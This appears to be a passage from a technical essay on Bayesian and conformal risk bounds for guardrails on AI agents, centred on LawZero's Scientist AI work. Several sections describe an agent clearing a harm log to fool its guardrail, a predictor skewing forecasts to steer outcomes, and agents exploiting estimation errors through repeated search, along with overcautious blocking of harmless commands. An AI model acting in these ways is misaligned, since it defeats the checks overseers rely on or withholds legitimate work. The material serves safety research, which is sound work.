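At α = 0.05, the supposed upper bound is less than a tenth of the average. A guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the deletion if it used this bound, but would block it if it used the plain average. About 95% of the average risk comes from the two models outside the set. The mistake is easy to miss because the two models in the set hold 95% of the weight, so 0.2% is a correct 95% credible bound.

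Suppose there is no backup, and the true model had a prior weight of 1%. With δ = 5%, α must be below 0.0005. The set then contains all four models, the bound is 90%, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. At α = 0.005 the set happens to be the same, but the theorem guarantees only about a 50% chance that the true model never drops out.

Evidence can bring the bound down again. Suppose a test restore succeeds 99% of the time if the backup works or runs late, 30% of the time if it often fails, and 0.1% of the time if there is no backup. At α = 0.0005, one successful restore removes the model in which there is no backup and lowers the bound to 30%. After four successes on separate nights, the model in which the backup often fails drops out too, and the bound is 0.2%, so the guardrail would allow the deletion.

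The rule for independent data would choose the model in which the backup often fails, because 0.04 × 30% is the largest product. The resulting bound of 30% is too low if there is no backup. Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for dependent data, which divides the largest product by δw₀. Here that gives 0.012/0.0005, or 2,400%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. Using the plausible set gives a better bound because it doesn't involve dividing by such a small number.

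The set is always finite, even if the list is infinite, because each model in the set raises the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1. With a top weight of 0.70 and α = 0.0005, the set contains at most 714 models.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each pull gives a random reward, and if the reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The setup imitates situations where something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

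Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded, and an arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has. Actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a world model, and all of them start out equally likely. The threshold is the average reward expected of the best arm across episodes. An arm whose average equals the threshold explodes half the time, and an arm that averages 1.3 less explodes about 10% of the time.

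The agent favours arms with high expected rewards and plays for up to 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated risk exceeds the limit C, and the episode ends if no arm remains. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of C. One used the true harm probability, which would not normally be available. The other three used the posterior average, the rule for independent data and the highest estimate in the plausible set.

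Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at C = 10%, since 25 steps with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time. At low enough limits, it allowed almost none. The posterior average also prevented explosions at low limits and allowed many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

The results for the plausible set depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked an arm, and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 10% so many episodes ended early that reward began to fall. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, even at the higher limits, and the agent earned little reward. Intermediate cut-offs performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward, sometimes the reverse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious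 as a low α, although its assumptions were false here.

In a second test, the agent pulled arms at random without guardrails or explosions, and the researchers checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. The true model's prior weight was 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once the cut-off α exceeds about 0.001. At large cut-offs, the bound was high enough far more often than guaranteed, but mostly for the safer arms. It was usually too low for arms with a true risk of 50%. A designer who looked only at the overall success rate would miss that the bound failed on the arms a guardrail most needs to block.

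These were also ideal conditions, because the true model was always on the list and the agent could calculate the posterior exactly.

### When the truth is not on the list

If the true model has no prior weight, the posterior can concentrate on one wrong model and later on another. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two models that are wrong in opposite directions. If one model gives heads a 25% chance and the other gives it 75%, each head triples the odds in favour of the 75% model and each tail triples the odds against it. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around 100, so the odds are something like 3¹⁰⁰ to 1 for one model or the other. The favoured model keeps changing as the tosses continue, so the posterior never converges.

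If heads counts as harm, the true harm probability is 50%. With α = 0.0005, there is about a 47% chance that after 10,000 tosses the plausible set contains only the 25% model. The guardrail's upper bound would then be 25%, half the true risk, with almost all the posterior weight on that model.

Collecting more data can make such an error worse. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows this in a simulation of a non-Bayesian method, which estimated a lower bound on the chance that every part of a system succeeds. The method used a statistical model that could match the success rate of each part and of each pair of parts, but put the chance of all of them succeeding together at 39% when it was really 33%. The bound should have been correct in 95% of runs. With 250 trials per run it was correct in 36%, and with 2,000 in only 1%, because the extra data narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong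 value.

Weaker results still hold if the list contains good approximations of the truth. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how much worse a model predicts the data than the truth does. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for lists that contain every mixture of their members. Under some technical conditions, the mixture closest to the truth stays in a suitable confidence set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. In the coin example, an equal mixture of the two models correctly gives heads a 50% chance.

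But relative entropy measures how well a model predicts all the observations together. A model can predict millions of ordinary commands almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the few that destroy data, so the closest model on the list may give too low a bound on harm.

### Choosing a cut-off without knowing the prior weight

Even if the true model is on the list, the designers have to set α without knowing which model it is. The plausible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which recommends a cut-off "a few orders of magnitude below" the true model's prior weight and acknowledges that designers would have to estimate that weight.

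Their agent imitates a human demonstrator. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to the demonstrator choosing that action, and it takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to choose. In a toy example, the agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly departed from their tastes. It had about half a million models of the demonstrator and used α = 10⁻¹⁴. If the models started out equally likely, this corresponds to an error probability of about five in a billion. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

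A tiny cut-off therefore need not stop an agent from acting. The imitator kept seeing choices that its models disagreed about, so the wrong models soon lost their weight. The bandit agent had at most 25 steps to learn from, and fewer if its guardrail blocked every arm. World models that disagree only about rare harms would take much longer to tell apart.

A countable list can be extremely broad. Cohen and colleagues suggest including every computer program that computes a policy, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. If designers listed world models the same way, a true model 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters) would have a prior weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹. With δ = 5%, α would have to be below 10⁻³⁰².

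Such a list can make a guardrail block harmless commands, because it also contains programs that copy the true model but add a false exception. One such program might predict that deleting a particular folder destroys the whole system. If the exception takes 50 bits, the altered program has about 10⁻¹⁵ of the true model's weight. This is tiny but still far above the cut-off, so once the data favour the true model, the altered program is in the plausible set too. Its harm estimate of 100% then becomes the upper bound for deleting that folder. Only running the command could refute the program, but the guardrail blocks the command. The list contains a similar program for every harmless command that the agent has not tried.

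Bengio and colleagues name this overcaution as their first open problem. They warn that simple models may treat harmless actions as harmful and still agree with any amount of data. A mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help by supplying the missing evidence. A prior that gives less weight to arbitrary exceptions would also help, but if the true model contained such an exception, the designers would need an even smaller α to keep that model in the set.

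Continuous families of models need a different rule, because each single model has a prior weight of zero and no α is small enough. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, compare each model with its own starting point and keep it if

posterior weight ≥ δ × its own prior weight.

For continuous families, probability densities replace weights. The ratio of prior to posterior at the truth never rises in expectation, so by Ville's inequality the truth stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The designers don't need to know the true model's prior weight. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that even a very inaccurate prior only widens the set.

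The low score group had no harms in 1,000 commands. If we assume all harm rates are equally likely beforehand, this rule gives a 95% upper bound of 0.99%, just within the 1% limit. The exact binomial bound was lower, at 0.3%, but the 0.99% bound holds even if the designers stop collecting commands whenever they like. The formula of Gupta and colleagues also lets them stop at any time, but it gives a much higher bound of 3%.

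Kirschner and colleagues show that the rule works for dependent data and for any family of models that contains the truth. Applied to a list of all programs, however, the rule would make a guardrail even more cautious than the plausible set does, because it no longer penalizes long programs. A program with a very long and arbitrary exception stays in the set as long as it predicts the data roughly as well as the models do on average.

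### When the agent can change the record of harm

The designers usually learn about harm from some record, such as a log of lost files, and an agent may be able to change that record. Bengio and colleagues consider two world models that differ only in how they define H. In the real-loss model, H = 1 when data are lost. In the logged-loss model, H = 1 when the log shows a loss. As long as the log is accurate, the two models fit the data equally well, so their relative weights remain the same as in the prior, however many correct labels are collected.

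If the log fails to record losses, the posterior shifts towards the wrong model. Suppose each model has a weight of 50%, and the agent runs a command that destroys files and clears the log. The real-loss model gave a 99% chance that the data would show a loss, and the logged-loss model gave 1%. The log shows no loss, so the real-loss model's weight falls to 1%. A second such command lowers it to about 0.01%, and with α = 0.0005 the model drops out of the plausible set. The guardrail would then treat any unlogged loss as harmless. The corrections for mislabelled cases in the calibration set would not help, because they assume a steady error rate and the agent's behaviour causes these errors.

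The plausible set can protect against the first such command. With a small enough α, both models are very likely to remain in the set for as long as the log works. If the real-loss model also counts tampering with the log as harm and predicts that a command will clear the log, it gives that command a high harm estimate, and the guardrail blocks it. The prediction may be hard to make if the agent finds an unfamiliar way to clear the log.

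### Open problems

The theorems assume the posterior is available, but calculating it is the hard part. For any realistic list of world models, calculating it exactly is infeasible. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems and suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior. Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the exact posterior with more computing power and no additional data, so the bounds could improve as AI systems become more powerful. That would be an advantage over safety methods that weaken as the systems they control become more powerful, although more computing power wouldn't fix a list that omits the true model.

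Finding the plausible set is harder still, because for each action the guardrail has to search the models above the cut-off for the one that gives that action the highest probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to sample models from a distorted version of the posterior. Missing one model that predicts a high probability of harm has the same effect as setting α too high.

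A complete model of the world may also be too large to handle. People considering a dangerous decision tend to imagine a few specific ways it could go wrong, and Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from similar partial explanations. Such bounds might also relax the requirement that a single model on the list be right about everything.

A definition of harm written in ordinary language raises a similar difficulty. Labelling enough examples by hand would be impractical, so the paper suggests learning a distribution over formal interpretations of the text. For example, "permanent loss" might or might not include files that a specialist could recover. Each reading would get a weight, and the guardrail would apply the strictest reading that remained plausible.

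The last problem on the list is that a learned estimate of the bound will contain errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them. The 2026 follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, allows for estimation error by setting a conservative threshold for withholding an output. It has a separate threshold for the remaining risk over a whole deployment, because many outputs that each pass the check can together pose a substantial risk.

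## Using a trained network in place of the exact posterior

The bound from the plausible set requires the posterior weight of every world model. A computer can calculate these weights for the bandit's 1,024 models. But a model of a real computer system might have to specify 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each backup works and which programs share a disk. That makes 2¹⁰⁰ possible models, or about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them. A practical guardrail has to approximate the posterior, so its designers need to know how far off the approximation can be.

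### Samples and ensembles

One substitute is a sample of world models, drawn in proportion to their posterior weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws the sample by a random walk. At each step, the program proposes a small change to its current model, such as switching one fact. It accepts the change if the new model has a higher posterior weight, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one. This ratio depends only on the two models' prior weights and their fit to the data, so the program doesn't have to add up the weights of all 10³⁰ models.

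In the long run, the walk visits each model in proportion to its weight, but this can take too long to be useful. If every route from "the backup works" to "the backup is failing silently" passes through a model a billion times less plausible, the walk will need about a billion steps to cross. A shorter run would show only one of the two possibilities.

Even with perfect samples, an average is much easier to estimate than a maximum. In the earlier example of deleting a directory, the average harm estimate was 2.2%, and 1,000 samples would estimate it with a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points. The upper bound of 90% came from the model with no backup, which had a weight of 1%. Ten samples would miss that model 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of including it requires 299. For a model with a weight of 0.05%, the same chance requires about 6,000.

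An ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation. The designers train perhaps ten networks on the same data from different random starting points, average their estimates, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. Even if the networks varied as much as ten posterior samples, they would usually miss the model with no backup. Real networks with the same design and data also tend to make the same mistakes. If the training data contain no broken backups, all ten may give the deletion a risk near 0.1%, and their agreement would be mistaken for certainty.

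### Training a network to give posterior probabilities

Amortised inference trains a single network to output the posterior probability directly. The designers draw a world model from the prior and simulate a record of observations from it. They give the network the record, but not the world model, along with a question whose answer they know in that simulated world, such as whether a certain command destroys data. They repeat this millions of times and train the network with a proper loss, such as the logarithmic loss. The average loss is lowest when the network outputs the share of simulated worlds with that record in which the command destroys data, which is the posterior probability. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes only one pass through the network.

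The network's output equals the posterior probability only at the lowest possible loss, which real training doesn't reach. The average squared error is at most half the excess loss, which is the amount by which the average logarithmic loss exceeds its minimum. If the excess is 0.0001, the typical error is at most 0.7 percentage points, and at most one query in 200 can be off by more than ten points. For an agent that runs a million commands a year, that could be 5,000 commands. The designers also can't measure the excess directly, because they don't know the minimum loss for a realistic problem.

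### Allowing for the approximation error

The guarantee for the plausible set still holds if the designers can bound the network's error. Suppose the approximate weights add up to 1 and the true model's weight is never more than ten times too small. Dividing the cut-off α by ten, from 0.0005 to 0.00005 in the earlier example, then keeps the true model in the set with the same probability as before. The lower cut-off also admits more world models, so the guardrail will block more actions. If the harm estimates can also be 0.3 percentage points too low, the designers add 0.3 points to the upper bound. If these limits on the error hold with 99% probability, the total error probability rises from 5% to 6%.

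A guardrail that uses the posterior average needs only a margin on its estimate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* states the rule for any interval. If the estimate is within e of the posterior probability, then

estimate between l + e and h − e ⇒ posterior probability between l and h.

With a limit of 1% and an error of at most 0.3 percentage points, the guardrail accepts only estimates below 0.7%. The paper suggests training a separate estimator of the error, so the threshold could be stricter where the predictor is less reliable.

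The rule allows larger errors on a small share of queries, but such errors can be more common among the actions the guardrail accepts. If 1% of all queries have larger errors and the guardrail accepts a fifth of all queries, up to 5% of the accepted queries could have them.

The margin also covers only the gap between the estimate and the posterior probability, not errors in the posterior itself, which may be large when data are scarce.

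### LawZero's predictor

The paper comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025. It describes a network called the Scientist AI predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and gives the probability that it is true. An example in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which the predictor might assign 5%.

The designers first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of computations count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something at a certain time and place. If an engineer writes that last night's backup worked, the data show only that the engineer wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate whether the backup worked. This should lead the network to explain what people say instead of imitating it.

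A second component, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that may bear on a question, such as "last night's backup worked" for a proposed deletion. The predictor then estimates the probability that the statement is true, and the risk if it is true or false. With the earlier figures of a 95% chance that the backup worked, a 0.1% risk if it did and a 30% risk if it didn't, the average risk is about 1.6%. In practice, the system samples several sets of such statements and averages the results. The Explainer only selects which statements to consider, and the predictor supplies every probability. But if the Explainer never generates a statement about the backup, the average may leave out most of the risk.

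The predictor's training objective has its minimum exactly at the posterior. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. Otherwise, a predictor could improve its score by influencing events. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game.

The formal definition involves relabelling equally likely futures, for instance by swapping heads and tails in all future coin flips, and requires training to treat the relabelled predictors in the same way. In one example from the paper, a marker moves left or right along a line, and each prediction influences the next move. A predictor with this symmetry can't pull the marker from both sides towards a point to the right of zero, because it would have to pull equally towards the matching point on the left. It could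 still pull the marker towards zero, which stays in place when left and right are swapped. The paper acknowledges that the property is hard to test from a network's outputs.

### Confident underestimates

For a guardrail, the worst kind of error is a confident underestimate of harm. The paper defines a failure of epistemic caution at a level ρ as a query where either

- the estimate is below ρ/2 but the posterior probability is above ρ, or
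- the estimate is above 1 − ρ/2 but the posterior probability is below 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 2%, a command fails this test if the predictor's estimate of its probability of harm is below 1% and the posterior probability is above 2%. A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of queries that fail the test approaches zero as training continues.

The proof combines the fact that every failure involves an error of more than ρ/2 with the assumption that the share of queries with errors above any fixed size approaches zero. Epistemic caution therefore follows almost directly from assuming that training works, and the paper doesn't estimate how much training that takes. For a risk limit of one in a million, the designers would set ρ at two in a million, so even an error slightly above one in a million could count as a failure. The result concerns typical queries, so a trained predictor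 may still be overconfident about rare ones.

### Withholding an output

The paper's guardrail uses the measure mentioned earlier, which is how much the log-odds of harm increase if the system releases an answer instead of withholding it. The predictor itself supplies the probability of harm in each case, and a decrease in the log-odds counts as zero. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system gives no prediction.

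In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the natural log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

If the software agent doesn't run a command, the probability of harm is zero by definition, and the log-odds of zero are negative infinity. The paper avoids this by raising very small probabilities to a fixed floor. A command with a 1% risk then increases the log-odds by 4.6 if the floor is 0.01%, but by 9.2 if it is 0.0001%. A plain limit on the probability is simpler here, and the log-odds rule is more useful when harm may happen even if the agent does nothing.

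Small rises can also accumulate. If 100 outputs each add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, the odds grow about 22,000-fold. The paper therefore has to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total rise over a whole deployment within its limit.

### The safety theorem

A predictor could be accurate on almost every question and still underestimate harm whenever that helps some plan succeed. The paper defines a predictor as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than the allowed total. The probabilities in this definition come from the exact posterior, so a predictor doesn't count as safe just because it reports low risks.

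The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It sorts all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior overall. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. Training may favour the dangerous ones within a band, so let K be the largest factor by which it increases their share. Then, at every step of training,

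P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ K × R.

If R is one in a billion and K is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. This follows because a limit that holds within every band also holds for any mixture of bands. But the theorem doesn't show that either number is small. With the same R, the bound would be 100% if training made dangerous predictors a billion times more common.

The paper argues that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Its example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

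The number depends almost entirely on the independence assumption, which the paper uses only as an illustration. If one predictor in 1,000 has a single fault that makes it underestimate every kind of gradual psychological harm, R is at least 0.1%, however many replies the harm requires. The paper's appendix acknowledges a similar weakness in its geometric argument for rarity, which can fail if the dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss and contain many of the possible predictors.

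The argument that K is small rests on consequence-invariance. Training never rewards causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if a feature that lowers the loss happens to be common among them. The paper suggests checking whether quantities such as training gradients can predict which predictors are dangerous.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Relabelling equally likely futures leaves the exact posterior unchanged | Proved |
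| Confident underestimates become rare with enough training | Proved, assuming that estimates converge on the posterior |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most K × R | Proved, assuming that K is finite |
| K and R are small | Argued informally |
| The predictor understands statements as intended | Assumed |
| A correct causal model has a prior weight above zero | Assumed |
| A guardrail with the exact posterior is safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |
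| Honest mistakes from too little data or computing power | Excluded |
| Misuse, adversarial queries, and agents built on the predictor | Excluded |

If K turns out to be large, a weaker result from the paper still applies. With enough training, the system becomes as safe as a guardrail with the exact posterior. This result doesn't depend on K or R, but it doesn't rule out a predictor that is dangerous partway through training.

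The theorem is of little help with the software agent. The paper considers harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, but the agent can wipe a customer database with one command whose risk was underestimated. For that kind of harm, the designers depend on the predictor's accuracy and their margin for error. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

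### Objections and progress

One objection is that a network trained only to predict might still develop a goal-directed process, because planning is useful for prediction. The paper replies that such a process could do harm only through coordinated errors, which are rare at any level of loss and which training does not reward. This reply assumes that K and R are small, which is the point in dispute.

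Another problem is that a network's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. LawZero's design makes some of this knowledge explicit, because the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. However, the paper calls this only a partial solution, because the network might contain beliefs that it can't express as statements.

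Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose that publishing a probability q for a bank run changes the true probability to 10% + 0.8q. Only q = 50% remains correct after publication. The paper proposes asking the predictor what would happen if the system released each possible value, and then releasing one that stays correct. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe answering such hypothetical questions accurately as an open problem.

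Critics also doubt that the approach can catch up with current AI systems in time. Rob Wiblin asked Bengio in an interview why leading companies weren't investing in it if it might produce more capable systems. Bengio said that he had not yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition kept the companies focused on small changes. He acknowledged that the approach might fail but thought the stakes justified trying it.

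The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it specifies what rewriting the training data must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. It proposes testing the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be weak evidence for it. Even 1,000 harmless predictors drawn at random from one band of losses would only show that less than about 0.3% of the predictors in that band are dangerous.

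In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

Bengio also wants to turn the predictor into an agent by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Choosing actions based on these estimates creates a statistical problem even if the predictor is honest.

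### Why the lowest estimate is too low

An agent that looks for the safest of many actions tends to pick one whose risk the network has underestimated. Suppose that 100 actions each have a true harm probability of 2%. The network's estimates are correct on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, or 1.25 points, so the lowest estimate averages about 0.75%. The probability that at least one estimate falls below the 1% limit is 90%, even though every action's true risk is twice that limit.

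Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The error appears only among the actions the agent chooses, so averaging the estimates for all 100 actions would not reveal it. That average is close to the correct value of 2%.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk also favours unfamiliar actions, because the network's errors on them are larger. Suppose 50 familiar actions each have a true risk of 1%, and the network's estimates for them have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Another 50 unfamiliar actions each have a true risk of 3%, and the standard deviation of the errors is 1 point. The lowest estimate in each group averages about 0.8%. An agent that picks the lowest estimate overall will therefore choose an unfamiliar action nearly half the time, and each time it does, it takes three times the risk of a familiar action.

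The exact posterior avoids this problem if the prior is right. A posterior probability accounts for all the evidence, so choosing an action because its probability of harm is low doesn't make that probability too low. The bound from the plausible set also holds under selection, because a single error probability covers every command. Approximating the posterior with a network brings the problem back, since the agent can favor actions whose harm the network underestimates.

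### Bounds for all the candidates at once

Adding an ordinary margin to each estimate doesn't solve the problem. A 95% upper bound for one action is its estimate plus 1.645 standard deviations (0.82 points). This bound is too low for 5% of actions, but if the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate out of 100, the bound for that action is too low 99.4% of the time.

The bounds must hold for all the candidates at once. The designers can ensure this by dividing the error probability among the candidates, as with the score groups. With 100 candidates and δ = 5%, each gets 0.05%, and the margin grows to 1.65 points. The lowest upper bound then averages 2.4%, above the true risk of 2%. All the bounds hold with at least 95% probability, so this guarantee covers whichever candidate the agent chooses. The guarantee remains valid if the errors are correlated, although the margin may then be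 larger than necessary.

| Actions compared | Average lowest estimate (true risk 2%) | How often an ordinary 95% bound fails for that action | Margin needed for all the bounds to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5% | 0.82 points |
| 10 | 1.2% | 40% | 1.29 points |
| 100 | 0.75% | 99.4% | 1.65 points |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | almost always | 1.95 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | almost always | 2.21 points |

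The margin grows slowly, but it can still make the agent useless. With a risk limit of 1% and a margin of 1.65 percentage points, the agent rejects even an action with an estimated harm probability of zero. For it to accept an action with an estimate of 0.5%, the designers would have to cut the standard deviation of the errors from 0.5 to 0.15 percentage points. If the errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, this takes about 11 times as much data.

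The guardrail can use a smaller margin if it checks the agent's chosen action with a second network whose errors are independent of those of the network used to choose it. The second estimate is then correct on average for that action, so the ordinary margin of 0.82 points is enough. But if the agent may propose another action whenever one fails, the check favors actions whose harm the second network underestimates. Allowing five attempts requires a margin of 1.16 points. The two networks also need different training data, and even then they may share some errors.

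All these margins assume bell-shaped errors, which is risky when an agent searches widely. Suppose one dangerous command in 10,000 gets a harm estimate near zero because of a quirk of the network. A search through 100 dangerous commands has a 1% chance of finding one, but a search through 100,000 almost certainly will. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible commands of 100 characters. A margin that covered all of them would be only about 15 points, but it would assume that the errors follow a bell curve out to 30 standard deviations, which nobody could check.

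Search also weakens the argument that errors will rarely combine to let a whole harmful plan through. Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps, and the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of the ways to carry out each step. If the errors are independent, an agent that tries each step once has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of completing the plan. An agent that can keep trying variations can complete it in about 10,000 attempts, or 100 per step, even though the predictor has no goal and its errors are random. If the system stops the agent after three blocked attempts in a row, the chance of completing the plan falls to about 10⁻¹⁵³.

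## Setting the acceptance threshold from labelled actions

Setting a margin for a network's errors requires some knowledge of how large those errors are. Designers can avoid this requirement by treating the network's output as a raw score instead of a probability. The guardrail then runs every action that scores below a chosen cut-off and sends the rest to the fallback. Using labelled actions, the designers can measure how much harm each cut-off would have let through and pick one that keeps the harm rate of the whole procedure within the risk limit. If the score ranks actions badly, the guardrail blocks more harmless ones, but the limit still holds.

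### Conformal risk control

Suppose the designers have n labelled actions. Starting from a cut-off that blocks everything, they loosen it as far as they can while

(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ C.

With 999 labelled actions and a 1% limit, the threshold may let through at most 9 harmful actions, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that the next action then has at most a 1% chance of being both harmful and let through. The method extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s to build prediction sets.

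The extra 1 stands for the next action, which has no label yet. Suppose someone knew that label and chose the cut-off using all 1,000 actions, letting at most 10 harmful ones through. If the order of the actions carries no information, the next action is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of those 10 is at most 1%. The designers don't have the last label, so they assume the worst case, that the next action is harmful and passes. Their cut-off is therefore at least as strict as the one chosen with full knowledge, and a stricter cut-off can't let more harm through.

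The proof does not require the score to be accurate, but the labelled actions and the next one must be exchangeable. The designers must also finish training the scoring model before they use the labels to set the cut-off. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this kind under the same conditions. Finally, tightening the cut-off must never increase harm. The software agent meets this condition because blocked commands count as harmless.

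With a 1% limit and fewer than 99 labelled actions, the rule blocks everything, because even n harmless actions give a value of 1/(n + 1), which is more than 1%. With more data, the rule can allow a harm rate close to the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases and continuous scores, the average harm rate is at most 2/(n + 1) below the limit. With 999 actions, the rate is between 0.8% and 1%, provided there is enough harm to reach the limit.

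That average runs over calibration sets as well as future actions, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains. The designers have only one calibration set, and the cut-off it gives them may be too loose. With 999 actions in each set, about 46% of calibration sets give a cut-off with a true harm rate above 1%, and 5% give a cut-off with a rate above about 1.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw similar variation when using the method to outline polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of each polyp that the outline missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

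Designers who plan to keep one cut-off for a year may want 95% confidence in that particular cut-off. They can get it by choosing a cut-off that lets through at most 4 harmful actions among the 999 labelled ones, instead of 9.

For the 3,000 commands in the calibration set, the basic rule allows 29 harms. The low and middle score groups contain only 15, so the cut-off moves up into the high group until 14 more harms have passed. If every command in that group has a 12% risk, the guardrail admits about 117 of them. It can run these commands despite a 1% limit because the guarantee covers the average across all commands rather than each one, and the many safer commands bring that average down.

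### Harm per proposal and harm per execution

Conformal risk control limits the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and get through. Blocked proposals count in the total. If an agent proposes 1,000 commands and the guardrail lets 100 run, of which 10 destroy data, the harm rate is 1% per proposal but 10% per executed command:

harm per execution = harm per proposal / share of proposals executed.

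A guardrail can meet the limit per proposal without checking the commands. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, point out that a doctor could satisfy a harm limit by treating a random share of patients equal to the limit. Likewise, a guardrail that ran a random 1% of commands would satisfy a 1% limit even if every command destroyed data. An agent that keeps proposing blocked commands would also lower its harm rate per proposal without preventing any losses.

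The rate per proposal is still useful for predicting total damage. If an agent will propose a million commands, a 1% rate means an average of at most 10,000 losses. But a user whose command the guardrail has approved will want to know how often approved commands cause harm, which statisticians call the selective risk.

The conformal risk control rule doesn't work for selective risk, because loosening the cut-off can lower that risk. If the strictest cut-off admits only one command and it is harmful, the selective risk is 100%, and admitting 99 harmless commands as well reduces it to 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct similar cases, where the loss can fall and then rise again, in which their rule gives an expected loss close to the maximum, whatever the limit.

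*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the average guarantee to such cases. The designers take the loosest cut-off at which the observed harm rate among accepted actions is at most C. How far the true rate can exceed C depends on how many places in the ranking the cut-off moves when someone removes one labelled action. Suppose the largest such move averages ten places among 3,000 actions. For a 1% limit, the theorem allows an excess of up to 2 × 0.99 × 10/3,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. The paper adds this excess directly to the rate per execution, but its own definition of the loss implies first dividing the excess by the share of actions executed. If the guardrail runs one action in ten, the excess is about 7 points.

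*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a related guarantee for a fixed list of cut-offs if the calibration set is large relative to the list. These results work better for limits of 10% or 25% than for the small limits that a guardrail against data loss needs.

### Bounding the harm among executed actions

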